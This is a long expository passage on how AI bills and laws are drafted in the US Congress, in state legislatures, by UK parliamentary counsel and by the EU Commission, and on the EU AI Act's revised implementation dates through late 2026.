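In Congress, an attorney in the House or Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel usually asks the sponsor such questions. Cross and Gluck (2020), who studied Congress's nonpartisan institutions, write that the staff of these two offices draft most of the text.

The attorneys work for members of both parties and do not choose policy. The House office's charter requires it to be impartial on policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). But a request has to wait for a drafter, and the member's staff have to answer the drafter's questions and accept the form of a federal statute. Some AI proposals get through these steps much more easily than others.

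### A request to the House office

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, covers many of them through private "Medicare Advantage" plans. Suppose constituents tell a representative that their plans used software to refuse to pay for treatment, and the representative wants a bill that stops plans from using AI to deny care.

An aide sends the idea to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. An advocacy group with the same idea would need to find a member first, because the office does not serve the public directly. Any member may ask for a draft, although the U.S. Code (2018) lets the office, with the Speaker's approval, limit the share of its resources that goes to one member. The Congressional Research Service notes that no House rule requires members to use the office for bills, so the representative could file an advocacy group's text unchanged.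 This seems unusual. Shobe (2014), in *Intertemporal Statutory Interpretation and the Evolution of Legislative Drafting*, found that the House and Senate offices had grown until professional drafters took part in virtually every legislative project.

The office's attorneys specialize by area of law. A bill on AI in Medicare would presumably go to the health attorneys, and a bill on deepfakes to those who know criminal or communications law. The wait for an AI bill can therefore depend on work unrelated to AI. If a committee is about to amend and vote on a large health bill, the few attorneys who could draft the Medicare bill will be busy.

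Everything the aide tells the drafter is confidential, because the office has an attorney-client relationship with members and committees. State offices make similar promises. Washington State's *Code Reviser's Office Procedures*, for example, assures legislators that staff will show a draft only to people the legislator authorizes. Confidentiality lets a member explore an idea and drop it without embarrassment. But a drafter who receives nearly the same AI bill from two members presumably can't introduce them without permission.

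### The drafter's questions

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting* (2026) lists the questions that a client should expect. They are largely the ones that full drafting instructions would already have answered. For the Medicare bill, the drafter might ask:

- Does the ban cover software that recommends a denial, if a doctor then approves it?
- Does "AI" include a simple program that rejects any claim with a missing billing code?
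- If a plan breaks the rule, must it pay for the treatment, pay a fine or both?
- Should the rule start mid-year, when plans have already set their prices?

Only the first two questions are about AI, but a wrong answer to any of the four could spoil the bill. The aide may not know the answers and may have to ask the representative, who may not have considered the questions either. An advocacy group that has already worked out the answers can save the office several rounds of email, which is one reason busy legislators find such groups useful.

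Research into existing law can change an idea even more. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Responsibilities of the Legislative Drafter* explains that most proposals deal with matters on which Congress has already legislated, as is true here. When a patient asks a Medicare Advantage plan to reconsider a denial based on medical necessity, the Social Security Act already requires a physician to make the decision. Medicare's regulations also require a physician or another suitable professional to review such a denial before the plan issues it.

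A bill that said only "a doctor must review every denial" would therefore add little. Perhaps the representative's complaint is that reviewers approve the software's recommendations without reading the patient's records. That calls for a different bill, which might specify what a reviewer must read or require plans to report how often reviewers overrule the software. By pointing this out, the drafter has changed what the representative wants without choosing any policy.

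Drafters can get help with this research. The Congressional Research Service has lawyers who specialize in statutory and constitutional questions, according to Shobe. Federal agencies also give technical assistance, from commenting on a draft to writing one to a member's specifications. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how agencies work, agencies often help regardless of the member's party or the bill's chances. The agency that runs Medicare, for example, could tell the drafter what plans already report about denials.

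The drafting offices used to do more constitutional work themselves. Baumann analyzed 500 opinions and memoranda from 1919 to 1969, when the two offices had a system for advising lawmakers on constitutional questions. Today's attorneys still have to watch for constitutional problems, and AI bills raise many of them. For example, a duty to label AI-generated political messages could conflict with the First Amendment.

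### House style

The drafter next decides whether the bill should stand alone or amend an existing statute. An amendment makes sense for the Medicare bill, because the definitions and penalties of the Social Security Act could then apply to the new rule. But the drafter must then write one part of the bill as an instruction ("add the following paragraph") and the other as if it were already part of that act.

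Inexperienced drafters can easily set the wrong deadline when they amend an existing law. For example, an advocacy group might supply a paragraph that requires regulations "within one year after the date of enactment of this Act". If the paragraph is added to the Social Security Act, "this Act" means that Act, and the deadline passed in 1936. A professional drafter would write "the date of enactment of this paragraph".

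Drafters also follow smaller conventions of wording. An aide's version might read "Plans shall not use AI tools to deny care." The House Office of the Legislative Counsel prefers the singular, because a plural can leave room to argue that one plan with one tool does not break the rule. It also prefers "may not" to "shall not", which can lead to obscure arguments about its meaning. If the aide's definition of AI "includes, but is not limited to" machine learning, the drafter will cut "but is not limited to" as redundant, because "includes" already leaves the list open. "Means" would close the list, so the drafter needs to know which the representative wants.

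Some kinds of AI proposal are harder to fit into House style. The office's usual template begins with a general rule, followed by exceptions, special rules and, near the end, definitions. "A developer may not release a covered model without testing it" fits that template, but "Developers should build a culture of safety" doesn't, because it has no clear action to require or forbid. The office might instead suggest a "sense of Congress" provision, which expresses a view without binding anyone. It also discourages most findings, the opening statements of fact that advocates often use to explain why AI is dangerous, but it will edit them if the member supplies a draft.

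The aide then reads the draft, shows it to people the member trusts, and asks for changes. A simple bill may need one round of changes. On a complicated bill, the aide and the drafter may go through the text together. The office calls this collaborative drafting and uses it to teach staff how legislation works.

### The "formatting only" track

A member who already has a text can decline nearly all of this. In *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, Burke, who heads the House office, told House appropriators in April 2025 that it had recently set up its first "formatting only" track, in which attorneys make the text look like a bill but give it no legal review. He explained that proposals serve "a variety of legitimate goals" and that some clients don't want a full review. Identifying those clients early leaves the attorneys more time for those who do.

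Burke's predecessor, Ballou (2019), told appropriators in *Statement of E. Wade Ballou, Jr., Legislative Counsel* that deadlines for floor votes were making it very hard to review proposed language properly. In those situations the office could at best format the language, though clients had not chosen this. The quality of the work sometimes suffered as a result.

The new track suits a bill that a member introduces to make a point and does not expect to pass, but it is riskier for an AI bill that is meant to become law. A trade association or an AI safety group could persuade a member to submit its text for formatting, and the result would have the same typeface, numbering and official appearance as a bill that an expert had spent weeks on. An error like the 1936 deadline in the Medicare paragraph might go unnoticed. Committee staff could still catch it later, but another member might copy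 the text first.

### The workload

Burke's testimony explains why the office wants to sort its clients. In the 118th Congress, which ran from January 2023 to January 2025, the office prepared 30,494 bills, while members introduced 10,564. The share of ideas dropped at this stage can't be calculated from these figures, because a member may ask for several versions of one bill or combine three drafts into a single package, and some introduced bills never went through the office. Still, much of the drafting evidently leads to nothing the public can see.

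The office also prepared 21,484 amendments in that Congress, 46% more than in the 114th Congress eight years earlier. Bills and amendments together come to about 52,000 texts. The office had 68 attorneys in the second year of that Congress, which works out to roughly 760 texts per attorney over two years, or three every two working days. Many were short, but others were part of large projects such as the annual defense bill, which was 1,008 pages long when it left committee. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to it and the House adopted 338, which brought it to 1,484 pages.

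In the first 60 days of the 119th Congress, in early 2025, the office received 5,623 requests for legislation, 72% more than the 3,271 it received in the same period of the previous Congress. News stories have since repeated the 72% figure, but it covers only those 60 days.

Burke appeared before the appropriators again on March 17, 2026, at a hearing recorded in *Valadao Remarks at Budget Hearing on House of Representatives* (2026). The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* reports figures from this testimony of 23,239 requests in the first 13 months of the 119th Congress, up only 5.7% from 21,979 in the same period of the 118th. Excluding the first 60 days of each Congress, requests fell by about 6%, from 18,708 to 17,616. Members therefore seem mostly to have made their requests earlier. An early surge can still cause a long queue, but it isn't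 evidence that demand has nearly doubled.

AI bills are a tiny part of this demand. Even if all 145 AI bills in Legis1's count had come through the House office and each had taken three requests, they would account for less than 2% of the 23,239 requests. An AI proposal competes for a drafter's time mainly with bills on other subjects, such as taxes, veterans and farms.

The office has hired many attorneys to keep up. It had 47 in 2018 and 73 in April 2025, but their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. The office's total experience, crudely measured by multiplying the number of attorneys by their average experience, rose by about 21%, while the number of bills introduced rose by 43% between the 115th Congress, which ended in January 2019, and the 118th. By the March 2026 testimony, the office had 78 attorneys, 58% of whom had served for less than ten years.

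Burke also described a "training bottleneck", in which the experts in an area of law have to teach new attorneys while drafting as much as before. The office hoped to ease this by rehiring four former attorneys, who needed no training, and by creating a "floater team" of two or three people who could move each week to wherever the queue was longest. Burke gave the health finance team, which would probably handle the Medicare bill, as an example of an overloaded team.

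Individual bills may also be getting harder to write. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. Burke told appropriators that bills may now need more detail, which adds to the workload, according to Roll Call's *Congressional agencies look for boost amid government downsizing* (2025). Stockwell (2026), in *FY2027 Appropriations Priorities*, a funding request from the advocacy affiliate of the Bipartisan Policy Center, argues that Congress must now delegate authority more explicitly. This matters for AI bills, which often leave technical questions to an agency. If Congress wants the Commerce Department to decide which models count as dangerous, the bill should explicitly give the department the power to define "dangerous", because judges might not accept its reading of an undefined term.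 The drafter should also ask the sponsor how far that power extends.

Burke warned in March 2026 that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", because outside drafts, whether written by people or computers, often take much longer to review and revise.

### What interviews with drafters show

Outsiders can't read the correspondence between drafters and their clients, so researchers who want to know how much influence drafters have must ask them. For *The Politics of Legislative Drafting*, Nourse and Schacter (2002) interviewed 16 lawyers on the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee and two people from the Senate drafting office, starting with each person's most recent drafting experience. They found that staff, lobbyists and professional drafters wrote the laws, not elected members. Some bills came from careful work by several offices, while others took shape at the last minute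 on the Senate floor. The staff valued clear text but thought some ambiguity was inevitable when time was short and the parties needed a compromise.

The earlier study's eighteen interviews are a small sample, and the Judiciary Committee is unusual because nearly all its staff are lawyers. *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside* (Gluck and Bressman, 2013) therefore surveyed 137 congressional staff in 2011 and 2012. They included staff from both parties and 26 committees, and 28 attorneys from the two drafting offices. Each answered the same 171 questions. The sample was not random, because no list exists of which of Congress's thousands of staff write legislation, but it is still far better evidence than the earlier study.

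The survey confirmed that members do not do the drafting themselves, and found that drafters knowingly ignore some of the rules judges use to read statutes. Judges tend to assume that every word in a statute adds something, but drafters said they sometimes repeat themselves to satisfy a political constituency. If an AI bill regulates anyone who "designs, develops or creates" a model, a judge might look for three different activities when the drafter only wanted to please three groups. Judges also tend to assume that a word has one meaning throughout an act, but several committees may have written different parts of it, so a broad AI package could easily use "developer" in two senses.

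In a second article on the same survey, Bressman and Gluck reported that partisan staff help members decide what a bill should do and write the committee reports that explain it, but nonpartisan drafters, who answer less directly to members, often take the main role in writing the text. Staff in members' personal offices were often young and had no legal training. Such an aide can tell whether a draft is about the right subject but may miss what an exception does. The drafter's interpretation of a vague request could then become the bill's policy without anyone having decided on it.

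Shobe, a former House drafter who also interviewed congressional staff, describes drafting more favorably. Shobe says it was once fairly haphazard but became professional over about forty years as Congress hired specialists. Both accounts can be true, since expert drafters can write precise text and still have to guess what a hurried aide meant. But Shobe's article dates from 2014, and the average experience of drafters in the House office has since fallen.

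This research is good evidence that drafters write much of a bill's text and make many small decisions in doing so. But none of the researchers followed a set of requests from the first email to introduction, so their work does not show how many ideas members dropped because a draft came too late or the questions were too hard.

### The state offices

States pass most American AI laws, and their drafting offices differ more than the two in Congress do. California's Office of Legislative Counsel has dozens of attorneys for 120 legislators, who work nearly all year. It also has more control over the text than the House office, because every bill needs a digest from the office that summarizes existing law and what the bill would change. Legislators must submit drafting requests by late January and introduce bills by a February deadline. In the 2025–26 session, each legislator could introduce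 up to 35 bills.

Under limits like these, a legislator whose AI proposal isn't ready in February can introduce a "spot bill", a placeholder that does little or nothing, and replace its contents later. The public then doesn't see the real text until the session is well under way.

New York's Legislative Bill Drafting Commission serves both chambers. Legislators introduce more than 15,000 bills in a typical two-year session, counting matching Senate and Assembly versions separately. Getting legislators to consider an AI bill is therefore harder than getting one drafted and introduced.

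At the other extreme, Montana's 150 legislators meet for at most 90 days every two years, so the order of drafting can decide whether a bill has any chance. According to the Montana Legislature's guide for members, a legislator's first five requests get priority, and any later request goes behind the first five of every other legislator. If everyone used their full allowance, a sixth request on AI could have 745 requests from other legislators ahead of it. Leaders of each chamber can ask for higher priority for ten requests each. A legislator may request a bill for a colleague, but it counts against the requester's own five.

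An AI advocate in Montana would do well to find a legislator willing to use one of those five requests before the session starts. In New York, the advocate could find a sponsor much later. An advocate who brought a proposal to California in March might need to have it amended into a legislator's spot bill.

### Outside sponsors in California

In most of the country, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California, that legislator is called the "author", and a "sponsor" is usually an outside organization that asked for the bill. The sponsor often brings draft text, looks for an author, finds witnesses for hearings and helps negotiate amendments. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, had three advocacy groups as sponsors: Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project.

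The system suits a legislator with few policy staff and a limited number of bills, because a group that arrives with text, supporters and answers to the obvious questions is offering to do much of the work. The Office of Legislative Counsel still puts the text into proper form and writes the digest, but its attorneys take instructions from the legislator and have no reason to ask whether a different group would have set a different compute threshold.

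Lobbyists for AI companies can sponsor bills in California as readily as safety advocates can. But the practice has one clear advantage over the one in Congress, because California committee analyses normally name a bill's sponsor, so opponents and journalists know whom to ask about it. A member of the US House can introduce text from an outside group without disclosing its source, and the drafting office must keep the source confidential. Even in California, though, the public learns only that a group supported the bill from the start and cannot tell which sentences it wrote.

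### Who sets the priorities

This account may overstate drafters' influence. Much of the evidence suggests that members and committees decide what matters and drafters respond. When a House committee schedules a vote on a health bill, the health drafters turn to that bill. Montana's leaders can move requests up the queue. Members of Congress also control how long the queue is, since they set the drafting office's budget. Burke asked for $18.4 million for fiscal 2026, about 25% more than the office had. If the chair of a powerful committee wanted an AI bill, attorneys would probably work through the weekend to produce it. A bill that waits two months for a drafter usually had little chance of passing anyway.

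The reply is convincing for bills with powerful backers, which include most bills that become law. It is weaker for ideas that nobody powerful has adopted yet, as most AI governance proposals were until recently. A new member with an unusual idea and one overworked aide depends heavily on how soon a drafter is free and how well the aide answers the drafter's questions. If the draft arrives after a hearing, the committee will discuss somebody else's text. The member can avoid the wait by taking a finished bill from an outside group and asking the drafter only to format it, but this favors groups that can afford lawyers.

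The easiest way for someone with an AI proposal to reduce the drafter's guesswork is to write full drafting instructions before looking for a member to sponsor the bill. The member's aide can then forward the instructions and will have fewer questions to take back to the member.

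## Drafting by governments: parliamentary counsel and the European Commission

In the UK and the European Union, an AI proposal needs support inside the executive before officials will turn it into legal text. British parliamentary counsel work for ministers, so an MP has no right to ask them for a bill. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes almost every proposal for an EU law. In the US, by contrast, any member of the House can ask its drafting office for an AI bill without the president's support.

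### The path of a British bill

Suppose Britain's AI minister wants developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A policy team in the minister's department would first work out what the duty should cover. It would also have to show that a new law is necessary, since developers already cooperate voluntarily with the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

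The minister then needs colleagues to agree, because British ministers must all defend the government's policy in public. The minister writes to the members of a Cabinet committee and asks them to clear the proposal. The Treasury may object to paying for a new regulator, or the Foreign Office may worry about the reaction in Washington. One senior minister can hold up a proposal for months, and the public doesn't see the letters.

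Even an agreed policy needs a place in the government's legislative program for the session, which usually lasts about a year. The opening section of the Cabinet Office's official manual, the *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025), covers how to bid for one. Departments ask for more bills than Parliament has time to pass, so another Cabinet committee chooses among them. It considers each bill's political importance, whether the department could manage without it, and how nearly ready the policy is. AI proposals are likely to do badly on readiness because so much of the policy is unsettled.

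Drafters can influence this choice without taking a view on the policy. In New Zealand, which has a similar system, a department must discuss its timetable with parliamentary counsel before it bids for a new bill, under rules from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2017). If counsel think the timetable is unrealistic, the bid must include that advice.

In the UK, the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel normally starts work only when a bill has a place in the program or the committee has given special permission. The department's own lawyers write the drafting instructions, guided by the Office's *Working with Parliamentary Counsel* (2011). The policy goes through two sets of lawyers, and counsel send questions back to the department before and after drafting the first clauses. This takes longer than when an aide emails a request to the House office in Washington, but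 it probably wastes less drafting, because British counsel mostly write bills that ministers already intend to introduce.

Counsel also advise ministers on Parliament's rules, including the rule that an amendment must fall within the scope of the bill. They can draft a bill narrowly, so that MPs have little room to add subjects the government would rather avoid. The finished bill goes back to the Cabinet committee for a last check before a minister introduces it.

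### The AI bill that never came

In July 2024, Britain's new Labour government promised a law on the most powerful AI models in the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the session. Ministers cautiously committed only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", Edwards and Bond reported in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* noted that the background notes to the speech listed no AI-specific legislation. Although the prime minister supported the idea, a bill was apparently not part of the government's program.

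Nearly two years later, the UK government still had no AI bill. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026 announced 35 bills, by the count in DLA Piper's *Westminster Watch* (2026), but an AI bill was "conspicuously absent", according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Other bills did cover AI. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Regulating for Growth Bill would let businesses test new products in controlled environments, and the Police Reform Bill would create a legal framework for facial recognition. Neither measure is aimed at developers of frontier models.

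Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, gave the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table, but no AI bill followed. A bill would need the support of both the AI minister and the business secretary. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far AI rules should go and which risks they should address. Four days later the AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law on frontier AI and opposed requiring tests before release by law, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026).

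Reynolds argued that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it regulated them. There is some support for this in GovAI research, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). But the UK had no frontier AI law, and the rate in the EU, which has one, was only four percentage points higher. Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law. California has passed one and still has access to the models, though it has more leverage than Britain because many of the developers have their headquarters there.

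MPs who disagree with ministers can publish a report, but they can't instruct parliamentary counsel. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. It found, for example, that the UK has no mandatory incident reports, no statutory powers to get access to models, and no power to halt a deployment. The committee warned that AISI's voluntary arrangements do not guarantee access to new models before release. Officials worry about access too, but they fear that a new regulator could make AISI lose the early access it has, Constantin notes. The ten gaps would make good headings for drafting instructions, but government lawyers will not write those instructions unless ministers want them.

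### Writing without government drafters

MPs and peers who are not ministers can introduce private members' bills. If ministers support one, they sometimes have parliamentary counsel help draft it. Otherwise the member has to write it, perhaps with help from parliamentary clerks, a law firm or an advocacy group.

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. Its nine short clauses required the Secretary of State, among other things, to create an "AI Authority" by regulations and to make regulations under which any business that develops, deploys or uses AI must have an AI officer. Read literally, that includes a small business that only uses a chatbot. The House of Lords passed the bill in May 2024, but a general election ended that Parliament before the Commons could consider it. Holmes introduced it again in March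 2025, and it lapsed when the session ended in 2026.

Leaving so much to regulations suits a private member, who has no department to work out the details. But it would also have let ministers, who had not produced an AI bill of their own, write the most important rules.

It is often easier to attach an idea to a government bill that is already going through Parliament. Several people tried this with the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers the computer systems behind essential services. The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause on emergency powers in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). Its definition of an emergency requires a compromise of "network and information systems", presumably to keep the clause within the bill's scope. The compromise must also involve an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre". But data centers often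 rent their computers to other companies. If an AI developer's agent escaped from rented servers, the developer could argue that the powers did not apply because the developer, not the data center, had deployed the system. Parliamentary counsel would probably have queried the clause's wording on this point.

Two peers, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, proposed a smaller amendment, listed by the UK Parliament, that would have added only "an AI product or service" to one definition. They wanted to find out whether the definition already covered generative AI. A probing amendment like this makes a minister explain the bill on the record, and its wording doesn't have to be perfect because its sponsors don't expect it to become law.

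Ministers used the same bill much more effectively. On October 12, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that the government would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including loss of control. The government tabled an amendment on October 19, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who criticized the process, wrote that the following Monday was probably the only real chance to scrutinize the new clause in either house. The drafting may have begun earlier, since Howse (2026) reported in early September, in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security.

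Smith describes the clause as giving very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalize those that refuse, while Telecompaper describes it as a way to understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Both accounts could be fair, because ministers will settle the details in later regulations after consulting industry, and a power can be much wider than the first use ministers have in mind.

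### Small states with few drafters

Many Commonwealth countries use the British model with far fewer people. In the *April 2026 Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel Newsletter* (2026), the retired drafter John Wilson writes that some small jurisdictions have no separate drafting office, and the attorney general's chambers draft the bills instead. He found this when working in Tuvalu and Montserrat.

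In August 2026, *Drafting law in the age of AI*, an article in the Jamaican newspaper The Gleaner, referred to a "chronic shortage" of legislative drafters. The newspaper interviewed Michelle Daley, the association's new president, but the phrase was its own, and it gave no figures. Drafters' careers are consistent with a shortage. Daley has held drafting posts in Jamaica, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Belize and Anguilla, and Wilson's career also included Fiji, Hong Kong and St Helena. Small jurisdictions seem to draw on a limited pool of drafters who move between them.

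Daley also pointed out that Caribbean countries often have no single website with all their laws. This limits the use of AI as a research tool, and must also slow down human drafters when they check a new bill against existing law. Daley criticized Commonwealth governments, too, for passing laws they don't enforce.

A small drafting office has to fit an AI bill around the budget and other urgent work. An AI law copied from another country to save time may depend on institutions that the office's own country doesn't have. A duty to send incident reports to an "AI Office" achieves nothing if the government has no such office and can't afford to create one.

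### How the Commission writes a proposal

Under the EU's treaties, its legislature can adopt a law only if the Commission proposes it, with few exceptions. The legislature has two parts: the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states. Either can ask the Commission for a proposal, and so can a million citizens by petition, but the Commission may refuse if it explains why.

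In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution with the full text of a regulation on AI ethics attached. But the Commission published its own text, the AI Act, in April 2021, and that became the basis of the negotiations. The Commission can also withdraw a proposal. In February 2025 it announced plans to withdraw its 2022 proposal for a directive on liability for harm caused by AI, although Parliament was still working on the text.

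The Commission has no equivalent of parliamentary counsel. Policy officials in the responsible department write the first draft, often not in their native language. They also write an assessment of the law's likely effects, which a review board examines. The board gave the AI Act's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020 and accepted a revised version the following March. Other departments comment on the draft, and the Commission's Legal Service checks its wording and whether the treaties give the EU power to act. The commissioners then adopt the proposal together.

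The EU has no general power to make AI safe. The Commission therefore based the AI Act mainly on the EU's power to harmonize national rules so that goods and services can move freely across its single market. As a result, the Act resembles EU law on the safety of machinery or toys. The provider of a high-risk system must check that the system meets the requirements and put a CE mark on it, and can then sell it in any member state. Product law mostly applies once a company puts a product on the market, so it is poorly suited to addressing the risk that a developer might lose control of a model in its own laboratory.

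The European Parliament, the Council and the Commission share a drafting manual, the Joint Practical Guide. It calls for clear, simple and precise text, and it warns against terms that belong to one country's legal system, because an EU law has to work in 24 languages. One of its examples is the French *faute*, a concept of legal fault that has no exact equivalent in English or German law.

### General-purpose models and the AI Act

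After the Commission proposes a law, Parliament and the Council each prepare their own version. Their negotiators then meet the Commission in private "trilogues", where they work through a four-column table. Three columns hold the institutions' versions of each provision, and the negotiators enter the agreed text in the fourth.

The AI Act changed a lot during this process. The 2021 proposal classified AI systems by their intended purpose and treated hiring as a high-risk use. A model that can write poems, computer code and letters has no particular intended purpose. If a startup adapted one for hiring, most of the duties would have fallen on the startup, even though only the original developer knew what was in the training data.

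The Council's version of December 2022 included general-purpose AI but left the detailed requirements to a later Commission act. The Council had been discussing the subject for about a year by then, although ChatGPT had come out only days earlier. Parliament's version of June 2023 put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models". In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules.

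The negotiators reached a deal in December, in a final session spread over three days. Developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, and if a model posed "systemic risk", its developer would also have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The main training run of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example fell just short of California's threshold but used nine times as many operations as the EU's.

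Lawyer-linguists, who specialize in comparing legal texts across languages, then revised the agreed text. All 24 language versions of an EU law are equally authentic, so if the German version had "and" where the English had "or", a court could not simply follow the English. Lawyer-linguists may correct and renumber provisions but may not change their substance. The negotiators had inserted the rule on which models pose systemic risk as Article 52a, and it became Article 51. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

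The finished Act has 113 articles, preceded by 180 recitals that give the reasons for them. The Joint Practical Guide tells drafters to keep binding rules out of recitals. But recitals are a convenient place for a phrase that one side could not get into an article, and judges use them to interpret the rest of the Act. Janet Erasmus, a Canadian drafter, warned in a 1998 poem reprinted by CALC that a preamble written for a day of triumph will cause trouble in later years.

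### What the Act left for others to write

The AI Act requires the training data of high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", but it doesn't tell companies how to measure that. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European organizations whose members are national standards bodies, to write technical standards that fill in such details. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its official journal, regulators presume that companies following the standard comply with the matching part of the Act. Technical committees, on which companies' own experts can sit, will therefore decide much of what the high-risk rules require in practice.

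For general-purpose models, the Act calls for a code of practice. Independent experts, including the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The code fills in details that the legislature left open. For example, the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as to someone's health.

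California and New York put their deadlines in statutes, which legislators voted on. The European deadlines are in a code of practice that companies may decline to sign, as Meta did, though a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. Specialists in AI risk had no right to draft any of the 2021 proposal, but four years later some of them were writing the code's safety rules, the most specific under the Act.

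The Commission can use "delegated acts" to change parts of the Act itself, including the list of high-risk uses and the compute threshold. These changes take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

### Where the dates stand at the end of 2026

The Commission had asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. The high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, and companies were concerned because they did not have enough standards and guidelines, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. One reason for the delay was to have the standards ready first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

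Observers expected a deal on the delay in late April 2026, but the negotiators disagreed over products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Mondaq (2026). They reached a deal on May 7, Parliament endorsed it on June 16 and the Council adopted it on June 29, according to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026). The amendments entered into force on July 27, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), only six days before the main duties they postponed would have started. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the new dates for high-risk systems, while Tech Jack Solutions (2026) notes that the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models did not change.

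| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as the ban on social scoring | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
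| High-risk systems inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

As well as the postponements, the omnibus added new categories of prohibited AI and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). As with the British cyber bill, legislators added these changes to a text that had to pass anyway.

### Who can get an idea drafted, and who finishes it

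A British minister with Cabinet support can have parliamentary counsel write a clause quickly, and a government with a majority can usually vote down everyone else's amendments. An idea that no minister supports will probably get no further than a private member's bill or a probing amendment. Advocates who wanted a British frontier AI bill in 2024 were still waiting for one at the end of 2026. The Commission has similar control until it makes a proposal, but then loses much of it because the European Parliament and the Council can add whole subjects, as they did with general-purpose models. This gave anyone who failed to persuade the Commission in 2020 three more years to persuade members of the European Parliament or national governments.

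Both systems delegate a lot, but to different people. British acts mostly delegate to ministers, whose regulations Parliament can reject but almost never amends. The cyber bill even contained a power for the Secretary of State to use regulations to change the consultation and parliamentary scrutiny that a code of practice must go through. Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to delete that power (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026).

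The EU divides the delegated work among the Commission, standards bodies and outside experts, and it puts more of the limits in the Act itself. If the Commission wants to raise the compute threshold, for example, Parliament or the Council can block the change. This makes it harder for one official to weaken or expand the law unnoticed. But it can also make the law depend on private committees finishing their standards on time, and when they didn't, the EU had to amend the Act.

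## Uniform and model law bodies

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) drafts laws for US states without waiting for a legislator to ask. Since 1892 it has done this for subjects where it thinks every state should have the same law. It wrote the act that makes electronic signatures valid in nearly every state. The ULC has not finished any text on AI apart from a 2019 act on self-driving vehicles. AI seems an obvious subject for a uniform law, since a company that sells one chatbot nationwide now has to follow several definitions of a chatbot.

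### From proposal to uniform act

The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has more than 300 commissioners, all lawyers who receive no salary for the work. The ULC says that state agencies, bar associations, private groups and individuals can all propose subjects. A standing committee on "scope and program" screens the proposals and usually recommends a study committee for those it likes. The study committee considers whether the states need an act and whether writing one is feasible. It reports to the screening committee, and the matter then goes to the ULC's Executive Committee, which decides whether to start a draft. A proposal can therefore spend years inside the ULC before drafting begins.

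If the Executive Committee agrees, it sets up a drafting committee of commissioners from several states. A "reporter", usually a law professor who knows the subject, writes the drafts. The American Bar Association sends advisors and interested groups send observers. The Uniform Law Commission's *Drafting Committees* explains that meetings are open to the public and that the commission posts the drafts on its website. Observers can argue over every line, but only the commissioners on the committee vote, according to the Virginia Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation's *Report of the Commissioners for the Promotion of Uniformity of Legislation* (2026).

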